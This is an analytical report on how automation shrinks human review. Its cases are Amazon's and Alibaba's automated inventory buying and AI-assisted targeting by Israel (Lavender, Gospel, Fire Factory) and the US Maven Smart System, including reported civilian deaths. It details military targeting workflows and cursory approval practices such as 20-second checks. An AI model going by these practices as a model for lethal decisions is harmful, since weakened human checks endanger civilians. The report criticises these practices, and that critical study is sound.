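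A target for untouched decisions is harder to defend, because it counts good and bad changes alike. If a team's software makes 1,000 decisions a week and the target is 95% untouched, the team can change only 50. If 60 decisions should be changed, the team must leave ten of them alone or miss the target. The target also makes the override rate harder to interpret. In the early trials overriding was easy, so a low rate at least suggested that staff found the orders acceptable. After 2015 it could equally mean that staff were holding back changes to meet their target.

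The account of these rules comes largely from former employees and Kantrowitz's book. Amazon (2020) acknowledged the programme on its website, using the name Hands off the Wheel, and endorsed the explanation that it was meant to move people to new work, not to eliminate jobs. Bhatia and a colleague, Salal Humair, used the phrase in the title of a 2022 talk, according to Amazon Science. Neither source gives the targets or the rules for approving a change.

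The programme took away work that Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, considered central to the job. She told Kantrowitz that managers lost the freedom to decide what to order for big holidays, but she also told Bloomberg, "It's a better model."

### What Amazon's staff check instead

Herbrich told Kantrowitz that vendor managers stopped choosing quantities and began looking for mistakes in the data used to set them. In one case, the software failed to forecast sales of some basic fashion products, including white socks. Herbrich ordered a review, which found 58,000 colour categories, many caused by misspellings. The forecasts recovered after staff standardised the colours, as TheWrap reports in a second excerpt. Entering a larger sock order by hand would have fixed one product without correcting the data.

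The workload leaves little time for such investigation. Herbrich said a vendor manager once handled a few hundred products and now handles 10,000 to 100,000, though an Amazon spokesperson said these numbers were only an example. A manager with 10,000 products and a 40-hour week has about 14 seconds a week for each product.

Amazon therefore uses software to check its automated buying. *Anomaly Detection in Automated Buying Systems*, a talk by the Amazon scientists Bishop and Mital, describes a buying system that draws on more than 100 other systems and produces hundreds of billions of recommendations a year. The checks compare the inputs with historical patterns to stop "egregious automated buys". For instance, if somebody enters a supplier's price as $1 instead of $100, the item looks like a bargain and the software may order far too many. A comparison with past prices should catch that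 error. It is less likely to help with a new product, which has no history, or with an order for 1,000 toys that looks sensible but ignores a television campaign. Bishop and Mital's summary does not give the share of bad orders that the checks catch.

In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and other Amazon researchers (2022) trained a neural network on past data to make buying decisions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out decisions and learns from a score. The score was the cash from sales minus the cost of stock, with later cash counting for less.

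Past sales understate demand when an item has sold out, so Madeka and colleagues used page views to correct the sales figures. Suppose 400 people view a product while it is in stock and 20 buy it, and another 600 view it after it sells out. If the later visitors would have bought at the same 5% rate, demand was 50 units, and a buyer who relied on the 20 recorded sales would order too few.

The learned policy beat older methods in simulations and in real use. Those older methods were also algorithms, so the comparison does not measure what Amazon gained or lost by removing vendor managers' judgement. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues later built known properties of good ordering rules into the network, partly to make its decisions easier to interpret (*Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, 2025).

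People at Amazon still decide whether to adopt a buying policy, the whole set of rules that generates the orders. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) explains that staff launch a policy or roll it back after experiments in the live supply chain. The effect on revenue takes weeks to appear because suppliers have to deliver the goods and customers have to buy them. The people involved can also disagree about the results, for example when a policy raises revenue but ties up more money in stock.

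These experiments can expose serious faults. Between 2018 and 2020, Amazon ran three of them on a new system for buying stock and placing it in warehouses. The first cut costs, but in the second "most things didn't work as expected", according to a scientist quoted in Amazon Science's *The evolution of Amazon’s inventory planning system*. The team fixed the bugs and ran a third experiment before the system went live in 2020. Unlike a vendor manager with 14 seconds, reviewers of a whole policy have months of evidence and a realistic chance to refuse. But a policy that does well on average can still order the wrong quantity of a particular product.

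Humair said hundreds of people at Amazon were answering questions from sellers and others about automated decisions, such as why they had more stock than before, and that a single answer could take hundreds of hours. A vendor manager who wants to change an order has to explain why, even though Amazon may need a long investigation to explain the original order.

### Alibaba makes the software's orders final

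Alibaba's buyers also used to receive recommendations they could ignore. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied a replacement in which the software's decision was final. Three of the four authors worked for Alibaba, and the fourth, Linwei Xin, was at Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. The school's article *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* describes the tests, which began in April 2020 at the Shanghai location of Freshippo, Alibaba's supermarket chain. From August 2020 to November 2021, the researchers compared human and algorithmic buyers at Tmall Mart, an online store.

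The first algorithm used information such as page views and social media trends. A second also estimated how suppliers would respond to an order. In Xin's example, doubling the usual order during a lockdown might lengthen the delivery time by 30% and cut the share of the order that the supplier delivers by 20%. A supplier that normally delivers 100 units in ten days would then deliver 160 of the 200 units ordered after 13 days. The shop would get more stock, but its shelves might be empty for three more days.

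Buyers who panicked during lockdowns seem to have made this mistake. They placed larger orders, and their products sold out more often. Large orders also contribute to the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in shoppers' purchases cause much larger swings in suppliers' production. The algorithm ordered more steadily because it had adjusted to changes in suppliers' behavior.

Liu and colleagues report that the algorithms reduced both stockouts and inventory compared with human buyers. This is a stronger result than reducing stockouts alone, which any buyer can do by holding more inventory. They estimate that for goods with sales of $10 million a day, the first algorithm could add $19 million a year to profit and the second $31 million, or about 0.5% and 0.8% of annual sales.

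The study compared final decisions made by software with those made by people, so it is less informative about mixed arrangements, such as letting a buyer change an order only after a supplier provides new information. The lockdowns also made it unusually easy to show the value of the second algorithm's predictions of suppliers' behaviour.

Alibaba first had algorithms order all the slow-moving products, such as toilet brushes, while buyers concentrated on fast sellers such as toilet paper. Each buyer had previously managed up to several thousand products, many of which hardly sold, and that number fell by 70%. For a buyer with 2,000 products and a 40-hour week, this would raise the time available to think about each one from 72 seconds to four minutes a week.

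By November 2021, algorithms were ordering more than half of Tmall's products. The Chicago Booth profile *Linwei Xin* gives a later adoption rate of more than 65% at Tmall Mart.

### DeepStock

The older learned system needed a separate model for each group of similar products. In June 2023 Alibaba and university researchers began work on a single model for all of them, according to slides by Xie, Hao and colleagues, in *DeepStock*. The project paper, by Xie and colleagues (2026), explains how they built familiar ordering logic into the network. Instead of naming a quantity directly, it sets a target for total stock:

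- target = c₁ × recent demand + c₂ × longer-term demand + c₃ × short-term forecast + c₄ × long-term forecast + c₅
- order = max(target − stock, 0)

"Stock" includes goods already on their way. The network sets the five coefficients, c₁ to c₅, using 190 pieces of information about the product, including its supplier, the season and upcoming promotions. If recent demand is 10 units a day, the short-term forecast is 15, and the network sets the coefficients for these two to 4 and the rest to zero, the target is 40 + 60 = 100 units. The software then orders 30 units if 70 are in stock, and none if 110 are.

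This structure made the network much easier to train. After ten days of tuning for each version, the one without it left products out of stock on about 10% more days and kept goods in the warehouse six days longer when tested on later sales data.

Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, calls the structure "guardrails", but the formula provides weaker limits than the word suggests. If the network set the value for recent demand to 400 instead of 4, the target would be 4,060 units and the order 3,990. Xie and colleagues explain that the network could in principle learn to undo the structure, so the structure steers training towards sensible orders but does not prevent foolish ones. A spending limit like those in factory software would stop the order for 3,990 units or send it to a manager. The paper describes no such limit in Alibaba's live system and does not specify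 whether a buyer can still change an order.

Alibaba introduced DeepStock in stages:

| Period | Products | Compared with | Time goods spent in stock | Stockout rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10% of imported products | The other 90%, before and after | Down 9.53 days | Down 0.83% |
| April 2025 | All imported products | A simulation of the old software | Down 1 day | No clear change |
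| April 2025 | 87% of domestic products | A simulation of the old software | Down 2 days | No clear change |
| July–August 2025 | All imported products | The same months in 2024 | Down 20% | No noticeable rise |

The pilot result looks the most impressive but needs the most caution, because Alibaba picked products with serious stock problems, and some would probably have improved anyway once an unusually bad spell ended. Comparing them with ordinary products does not remove that effect. The 20% fall could also reflect other differences between the two summers. The April 2025 estimates are smaller and more believable, though they depend on how well the simulation reproduced the old software.

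Alibaba estimated that the April improvement amounted to a 350 million RMB (about $50 million) reduction in stock, or 7% of an assumed total of 5 billion RMB. Tying up less money in stock would save about 13.3 million RMB a year. By October 2025 DeepStock was ordering every product that Alibaba itself stocks and sells on Tmall. This covered more than 100,000 products in about 20 warehouses, or over a million combinations of product and warehouse.

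The rollout included the fastest-selling products, the kind that human buyers had still ordered themselves in 2021. In April 2025, the domestic products in this group spent four fewer days in stock. But DeepStock was replacing older software there, so its results do not show that it outperforms a good human buyer on such products.

People still influence the orders through the objective the system is trained to meet. Managers set goals such as service levels, and the system turns them into weights for training. In one set of tests, Alibaba treated a 1% cut in the stockout rate as worth about as much as a two-day cut in the time goods spend in stock. A small change in such weights could affect a million order decisions.

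### Labour, volume and accuracy

Amazon's main pressures were the number of products and the cost of the people buying them. Kwon told Bloomberg that the company had "a lot of expensive employees" doing work that software should do. The retail business also compared badly with Amazon's marketplace, where outside merchants sell their own stock. One person on the marketplace side might achieve more growth than a retail team of 15, and one source put the marketplace's operating margin at 10%, against 5% for retail. A former employee told Kantrowitz that some retail teams shrank from 12 people to three in two years, and that most of those who left the retail jobs moved to other roles. Accurate forecasts made automation possible, but the targets suggest that Amazon required managers to get permission to intervene partly because it wanted to be sure of the labour savings.

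Buyers at Alibaba were spending time on thousands of products that rarely sold, and measured results gave the company a reason to stop them from ignoring the software. By the time of DeepStock, Alibaba largely wanted to save scientists' labour. The earlier learned system needed a dedicated team of scientists, while simpler forecasting software needed engineers and only one or two scientists.

Alibaba could still have people review every order, but it would now be expensive. If each of a million combinations came up for review once a week, reviewers would have about 143,000 decisions to make a day. At 30 seconds each, that would occupy about 150 people working eight-hour days. DeepStock's estimated saving on capital would cover only about 89,000 RMB (roughly $12,000) a year for each of them. Spending five minutes on each of the most unusual 1% of orders would take about 15 people, so the volume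 of orders, though a good reason not to review them all, is a much weaker reason to review none.

### What the buyers knew

A buyer's most useful knowledge is often about upcoming events. After the Tmall study ended, Xin still thought algorithms alone could not manage products with frequent promotions and price changes, because those required coordination with departments such as marketing. By 2025, DeepStock took upcoming promotions as an input, and Amazon's forecasting model could also account for planned events. Once someone records a promotion, the software can use that information in every warehouse without waiting for a buyer to notice it.

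Recording the date may not be enough, because Alibaba aims to retrain DeepStock about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, which may not contain a promotion of the same size. Xie and colleagues chose July and August for their year-on-year comparison because those months had no major promotions, so the comparison provides little evidence of how the system performs during one.

Xin noted that suppliers may give a human buyer private information that a model cannot capture, and may find it "weird" to have no person to deal with. At Amazon, a web portal took over negotiations for some short-term sales in about 2016. Emory University's *Do Wholesalers Discriminate Against AI in Procurement Practices?* describes research by Cui and colleagues, who believe that wholesalers may quote higher prices to a machine than to a person. If so, a retailer could overpay even when it buys the right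 quantity.

Amazon has a similar problem with the independent merchants who use its warehouses. They may know that a new product is about to become a hit, but Piyush Saraogi, the vice president responsible for the warehouse service, called using such knowledge at scale "unchartered territory". These merchants can decide how much stock to send, within Amazon's limits, whereas a toy maker that sells to Amazon has to persuade it to buy more.

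The simplest way to keep that maker's information would be to let the vendor manager enter the campaign and the expected rise in sales as an input, without counting the entry against a target. Amazon would then need to compare the prediction with actual sales, because a supplier that gets paid for every unit Amazon orders has good reason to exaggerate.

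## Israeli strike planning in Gaza

Amazon took most individual orders away from its buyers because there were too many products to review. Israeli intelligence officers have described a similar problem with the number of bombing targets in Gaza after October 2023, but the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) kept human approval. One officer said it took about 20 seconds to approve a person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target.

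Accounts of the war often run Lavender together with two other Israeli systems.

| System | What it deals with | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) | Buildings and other structures | Suggested targets |
| Lavender | People | Ratings of how likely each person is to be a militant, according to officers; a database for cross-checking intelligence, according to the IDF |
| Fire Factory | Targets the military has already approved | Munition loads, aircraft assignments and a schedule |

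### How Fire Factory plans a raid

Fire Factory is the system that allocates resources. According to a Bloomberg report carried by The Japan Times (2023), it calculates munition loads for approved targets, ranks the targets, assigns thousands of them to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. US planners do much the same work largely by hand when they draw up a master air attack plan.

An IDF official told Bloomberg that human operators vet and approve both the individual targets and the raid plans. Operators first decide whether the military may attack a house, and later decide which aircraft will attack it, when, and with what weapons. If they approve the wrong house, Fire Factory can still produce a good plan for bombing it.

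Colonel Uri, an IDF technology officer, told Bloomberg that work which once took hours now took minutes, plus "a few more minutes for human review", according to the Jerusalem Post. A five-minute review of a raid on 50 targets would allow six seconds per target. Uri also admitted that he was sometimes satisfied with "traceability, not explainability", meaning that people can follow the critical parts of a process without knowing how a neural network reached its answer. That is reasonable for a schedule, because a reviewer can check the bombs and flight times, but it is a poor standard for deciding whether somebody is a militant, because the reviewer needs to judge the reasons.

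The Jerusalem Post article also confuses these systems by treating Fire Factory as the IDF's bank of targets. Later reporting on Gaza focused on how the military found its targets, so much less is known about what happened to Fire Factory's plans there.

### Gospel and the target bank

The target bank is a store of locations the IDF has vetted in advance. Before the war, analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources, and then a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it, according to a December 2024 investigation by The Washington Post. Gospel sped up the search for targets by combining the results of hundreds of algorithms. One scanned satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide digging. The tools did a week's work in 30 minutes.

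The former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, claimed that the IDF used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, that the machine produced 100 in one day, and that the military attacked half of those 100 (The Jewish Press, 2024). Bob (2023), in *Inside the IDF's Intelligence Target Bank Headquarters*, reported that staff could confirm a new target in three minutes instead of 24 hours. At that speed one analyst could confirm Kochavi's 100 targets in five hours. The IDF believed its standards were higher than ever, and most of the staff were experienced and had taken a three-month targeting course.

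Analysts could view the information behind a prediction, but The Washington Post reports that senior commanders' daily summaries did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. A commander who wanted to be more sceptical of the algorithms therefore could not tell which targets to question.

*Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the IDF's stated goal was a "complete match" between Gospel's recommendation and the analyst's. A complete match, like a low override rate, could mean that the analyst accepted every recommendation.

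### The 20-second check

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published an investigation of Lavender. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) is based on the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to find targets. One, "B.", was a senior officer who had used Lavender, and another, "A.", had served in a target operation room. The officers were well placed to describe the checks in their own units, but less so to know what other units did or what commanders considered before ordering a strike. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) drew on the same six accounts, so it does not independently confirm them.

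The officers said Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants and then gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100. People above a threshold became potential targets. Four officers said the system marked about 37,000 people at one stage. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90% were correctly linked to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence on each person.

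B. described spending 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day. The check was whether the target was a man, which B. could usually tell from a voice recording. If so, the strike could go ahead, subject to an assessment of expected civilian harm. Officers assumed Lavender had made a mistake if the target was a woman, because the armed groups' military wings had no women.

The 20-second figure was B.'s estimate of the time B. spent on each check, although +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* later attributed it to "intelligence officers" in general. What B. checked matters more than how long it took. Suppose Lavender wrongly marks 100 people, including ten women. The check would remove the ten women and let the other 90 people through, even if it took an hour.

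B. may have had time for longer checks. Checking fifty targets takes about 17 minutes at 20 seconds each, and a little over four hours at five minutes each. Other duties may have filled the rest of the shift, but B. said the short check "became the protocol" because Lavender was usually right, which is how automation bias often develops.

The 90% figure is a limited guide to Lavender's accuracy. B. said that officers lowered the threshold on days with too few targets, which probably let in more people with weak links to Hamas. A sample taken before the threshold was lowered could not measure accuracy afterwards. The definition of a militant was also loose. One source who had worked with the data scientists said that the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. Even when a phone was correctly linked to a Hamas militant, someone else could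 be holding it. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given a phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

A 10% error rate across a list of 37,000 people would mean that 3,700 were wrongly marked. Nobody has established that the rate applied to the whole list, or how many of the people on it the IDF attacked.

### Civilian deaths and the choice of bomb

Two of the officers said that early in the war they were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant. The army sometimes accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a senior commander.

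The evidence for the limit of 20 is stronger. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) describes an order that the military leadership issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas-led militants attacked Israel and killed up to 1,200 people. The order let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians per strike and attack even the lowest-ranking fighters. For the investigation, The New York Times reviewed military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped vet, approve or strike targets.

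Three of Abraham's sources said the army used only unguided bombs against junior militants marked by Lavender, to save expensive guided ones. "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people," one officer said. In allocating weapons, the army valued killing a junior militant at less than the cost of a guided bomb. The rule spared some people in high-rise buildings, where a strike would have needed a more precise weapon. In smaller buildings, the shortage of guided bombs put residents at greater risk, because an unguided bomb could destroy the whole house.

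### The military's account

The IDF (2024) rejects the claim that software chose targets. It set out its position in June 2024 and updated it on 19 October 2026. Under its procedures, a trained analyst must always identify the target, after independently examining the basis for anything Gospel suggests, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, considering the military advantage and expected civilian harm in each case. The IDF says Lavender is a general-purpose database that connects intelligence about members of armed groups, and that a person's presence in it cannot be the sole basis for an attack.

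The IDF also argues that these tools reduce mistakes by giving analysts more relevant and up-to-date information. That is plausible if the analysts then do the full examination. The IDF's statement includes no figures for how long analysts spend on a target or how many suggestions they reject.

In a reply published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), the IDF denied that it used any AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether a person was one. That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture quoted by Abraham, in which the commander of a military AI centre described ranking people by their resemblance to known militants and setting a threshold. The commander did not name Lavender and stressed that people made the final decisions.

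Other evidence about Lavender is mixed. Three people told The Washington Post that it scored individuals. Sixteen soldiers and officials told Kingsley about databases, including Lavender, that listed suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. This description is closer to the IDF's account.

The IDF replied that the clear majority of the munitions it used were precision-guided and that aircraft systems helped pilots drop the others accurately. US intelligence estimated in December 2023 that about 45% were unguided. A majority could therefore have been guided even if the IDF used only unguided bombs on junior militants' homes.

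*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, finds the IDF's and the officers' accounts at least partly compatible. The IDF describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did, so both can be accurate if units broke the rules or treated a very brief look as an examination. At least eight officers told Kingsley that verification varied between units. Some units confirmed that a person was a militant only after hearing them discuss a role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The IDF denied that this was policy and said superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

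The Washington Post found similar variation. Vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took anywhere from three minutes to five hours, so B.'s 20 seconds was probably not typical of the whole campaign. But another person told the newspaper that at certain times analysts had to confirm only that the target was male, which supports B.'s account of what the check involved.

### How the checks shrank

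Kingsley and The Washington Post describe several changes that left an approval step in place but gave the approver less to check.

| | Before the war | Early in the war |
|---|---|---|
| Militants the IDF pursued | Mainly senior commanders | All ranks |
| Human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction | Two pieces | One, and none in some cases |
| Civilians at risk per strike | Often none, sometimes up to five, rarely ten or more | Up to 20 as standard |
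| Estimate of who was in a building | Commonly, close surveillance of the building | Often, phone use across the neighbourhood |

Demand for targets drove much of this. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force used up much of the target bank within days. Five officers said many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day, and B. recalled superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." By 2 November 2023 the IDF was crediting Gospel with helping it strike 12,000 targets, or more than 400 a day.

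Under this pressure, officers lowered the standard of evidence to get enough targets. Without consulting anyone senior, one of Abraham's sources added about 1,200 people to a tracking system because the number of attacks had fallen. The system, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked person came home.

Some officers defended the short checks. One thought a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time during a war. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger can distort judgement, but that is a reason to add a second source of evidence, which would help catch errors by both the soldier and the software.

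The commander's approval relied on a rough estimate of how many civilians were present. The IDF divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate the share of residents who remained in each. If the estimate for a sector were 20%, a building that housed 40 people before the war would count as holding eight. If 25 people were sheltering there, a commander applying a limit of 20 would approve a strike that the limit should have prevented. Three officers told Kingsley that the model did not account for how people crowd together in wartime. It also depended on phones working during power cuts.

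The estimates could be hours old by the time of the strike. In mid-November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group allied with Hamas, seven hours after officers had last checked his location. The strike killed two women, and the money changer was no longer there. Several hours is enough time for another check, so the military often lacked staff and surveillance rather than time, unlike a Patriot crew, which has little time to respond to an incoming missile.

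### Software or policy

Zach Campbell, a Human Rights Watch researcher, told +972 Magazine that the technology was a problem but that its use depended on "human decisions". The timing supports this view, because the order to pursue all ranks and risk 20 civilians came on the first day of the war, about two weeks before the army reportedly approved the routine use of Lavender's lists.

Two attacks on the same man show how a change of policy could make strikes deadlier without any new way of identifying targets. In 2014 the IDF telephoned two neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile before bombing the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander. Everyone escaped. The 7 October order made warning projectiles optional. On 10 October 2023 the IDF bombed without warning the house where al-Najjar was visiting relatives. His brother said the strike also killed 20 members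 of the extended family.

The pace of bombing also fell while the software was still available. Kingsley reports that Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks, about 600 a day, and fewer in the next eight months combined, under 125 a day. From November, Israel conserved ammunition and halved the number of civilians officers could endanger when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat. The comparison is imperfect because there was a ceasefire in late November and mass displacement made it harder to find people at home.

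But to attack every low-ranking militant, the army needed a way to find them. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war, and intelligence staff had investigated a few dozen senior ones by hand. Commanders decided to attack junior militants and how many civilian deaths to accept, and the software made it possible to apply those decisions to tens of thousands of people. Policy seems to explain more of the killing than the software does, though without the software the army would probably have run short of junior targets much sooner.

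Lavender's share is especially uncertain because Abraham's sources disagree about timing. One officer, "E.", whose account appears in the AI Incident Database's copy, said mass attacks on junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. If so, they were ending at about the time the army approved the routine use of Lavender's lists. Another source said the target list did not include everyone Lavender had marked until after Israeli brigades entered Gaza, a few weeks into the war. Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document when or where the military used these tools, or how much it combined them with other intelligence.

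### Newer planning software

Colonel Rotem Beshi, who commands an IDF data unit called Matzpen, told The Jerusalem Post in 2026 that a new system, LOCHEM, handled all the planning for Israel's attacks on Iran in that year's war. Matzpen's software helped set priorities and plan whole waves of strikes, much as Fire Factory assembles a raid. Beshi listed approval as a separate step between planning and attack. Some of the data for a decision had taken days to gather and now took hours or minutes, and Matzpen wanted to cut nearly all urgent processes to minutes. Beshi declined to explain how the system had affected priorities among the thousands of Iranian targets.

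The interval can be even shorter for smaller strikes. Ynetnews' *The bots struck at dawn* describes a command system, Tzayad, that shows an operator an enemy truck and prompts the operator to decide whether to strike it, all in less than a minute. A quick decision is easier to justify for a truck, which may soon drive away, than for a man asleep at home.

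## The Maven Smart System and the 2026 Iran war

US forces used the Maven Smart System in the 2026 Iran war, while Israel planned its attacks with LOCHEM. Maven puts intelligence from many sources on one map, suggests which unit could hit a target, and passes on the order once a person has approved it. It helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February. That day at least one US missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab, reportedly killing about 120 children.

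### From a detection to an order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The software company Palantir became its main industry partner after Google withdrew in 2018. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, draws on public demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes an Army version, based on interviews with its users and developers. Their accounts suggest this sequence:

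| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Merge data | Puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on one map | Chooses which algorithms to run |
| Detect | Draws a yellow box around a possible target | Confirms or corrects the label |
| Nominate | Carries the request up the chain of command | Checks that the target is lawful and ranks it |
| Match | Ranks the units that could strike it | Picks one |
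| Order | Sends the order to the firing unit | Approves the strike first |
| Assess | Shows footage and stores damage reports | Judges the result |

Merging the data saves a lot of labour. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In a ten-hour shift, that leaves 18 minutes for analysis. Software that halved the time spent gathering data would free almost five hours.

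Maven can mislabel objects at the detection step. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Newer models may do much better, but with error rates this high, a person had to confirm the labels. Probasco found that soldiers switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling. They had learned the software's weaknesses through repeated exercises, which Patriot crews in 2003 had little chance to do.

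Matching units to targets is a form of weapon-target assignment. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven identified the best-placed unit and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. If a missile launcher will drive away in 20 minutes, and a rocket battery can hit it in five minutes, a jet in 15 and a drone in 30, software that ranks them by time will put the battery first. A commander might prefer the jet if the battery is nearly out of rockets, but Maven can show that shortage only if it receives the battery's ammunition records.

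Maven also uses Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Such models can search for patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action. Accounts of Claude's role in Iran differ. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The difference may only be one of wording, but it matters for approval because an officer can agree to a suggested target without having to make the case for attacking it, as a point of interest would require.

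### From one Army corps to 100,000 users

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which specialises in rapid deployment, first tested Maven in August 2020. The test did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. The corps kept working on the software through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Developers worked beside the soldiers in cycles of about 90 days, and by 2022 Maven was central to the corps' targeting.

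General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps in 2020, wanted it to be the Army's first "AI-enabled" corps. He later took over US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, and brought elements of Maven along, as Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports. By 2024 Central Command was feeding 179 data sources into the system.

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He linked the latest growth to the Iran war. Many of these users probably play no part in choosing targets, since the Pentagon is extending Maven to logistics, readiness and budget data (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

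On 9 March, nine days after the war began, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg issued a memo ordering the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the budget. Bloomberg (2026) reported that the memo said this would enable rigorous testing standards and create clear lines of accountability for Maven's performance. By then, US forces were using the system widely against Iran.

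### Twenty people for two thousand

Probasco's 2024 paper reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its cell, showed it could match the performance of the "time-critical targeting cell" from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That earlier cell handled urgent targets and "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members", and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history. Supporters of Maven often make a broader claim, that it lets 20 people do targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003.

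Those headcounts may not cover the same work. The figure for 2003 seems to include everyone who supported the cell, while the later figure covers only the cell itself. At least 21 companies helped develop the Army's version of Maven, and some of their engineers worked alongside the soldiers during exercises. If another 180 people elsewhere had supported the 20 in the cell, for example, the reduction in staff would still be very large, but it would be tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

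The paper does not report how many targets each cell handled, how long each one took or what share were mistakes. The corps also achieved its result in exercises, which ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets. An exercise can show that a small team works quickly, but a practice target is normally what its label says it is. Unless the organisers deliberately mislabel a target, the exercise doesn't test whether anyone would notice that a military building had become a school.

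The comparison is therefore decent evidence that Maven saves labour, but much weaker evidence about the quality of the decisions. CSIS also asserts that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no measurements of either.

Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people split the work, with one person making each decision, they would have 72 seconds per decision. A single commander would have 3.6 seconds, so in practice the commander would have to delegate most decisions or approve targets in groups.

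### A thousand targets in a day

CSIS describes the first day's total as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Stanley later said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The US military had not previously carried out precision strikes at this rate in modern times, according to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*. Maven's contribution is hard to isolate, because the total also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were available and how much staff had planned beforehand.

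On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. He did not say how long the humans spent on each decision. Nobody has published a review time for Iran comparable to the Israeli officer's figure of 20 seconds, and RUSI concluded that the degree of human oversight "remains unclear".

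Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets gives 86 seconds per target, which is not the review time because several people can review targets at once and much of the work came earlier. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official said that specialised analysts designate buildings as targets years in advance, with layers of oversight. A target may then go unreviewed until commanders consider a strike.

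Commanders also had time to recheck targets before this war. Twenty-five senators wrote in a July letter that the administration had spent weeks planning it (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Hypothetically, ten reviewers working eight hours a day for three weeks could have spent about 100 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. At the campaign's average pace of 340 targets a day, they would have had about 14 minutes for each. Lack of time is thus a better explanation for mistakes later in the war than for mistakes on its first day.

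The pressure for speed continued after the first weeks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee on 30 April that the United States "absolutely" had to stay ahead in AI, and gave targeting cycles as one example (Good Morning America (2026)).

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school shared a block with a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The building was once part of the base, but appears to have been walled off and turned into a school between 2013 and 2016, so it had probably been a school for at least nine years before the strike.

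Iranian state media said the strike killed at least 168 children and 14 teachers, according to a CNN story republished by KSL, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The senators' letter cites reports that at least 175 people died, about 120 of them children. Munitions experts found that fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to have used in this war (Just Security).

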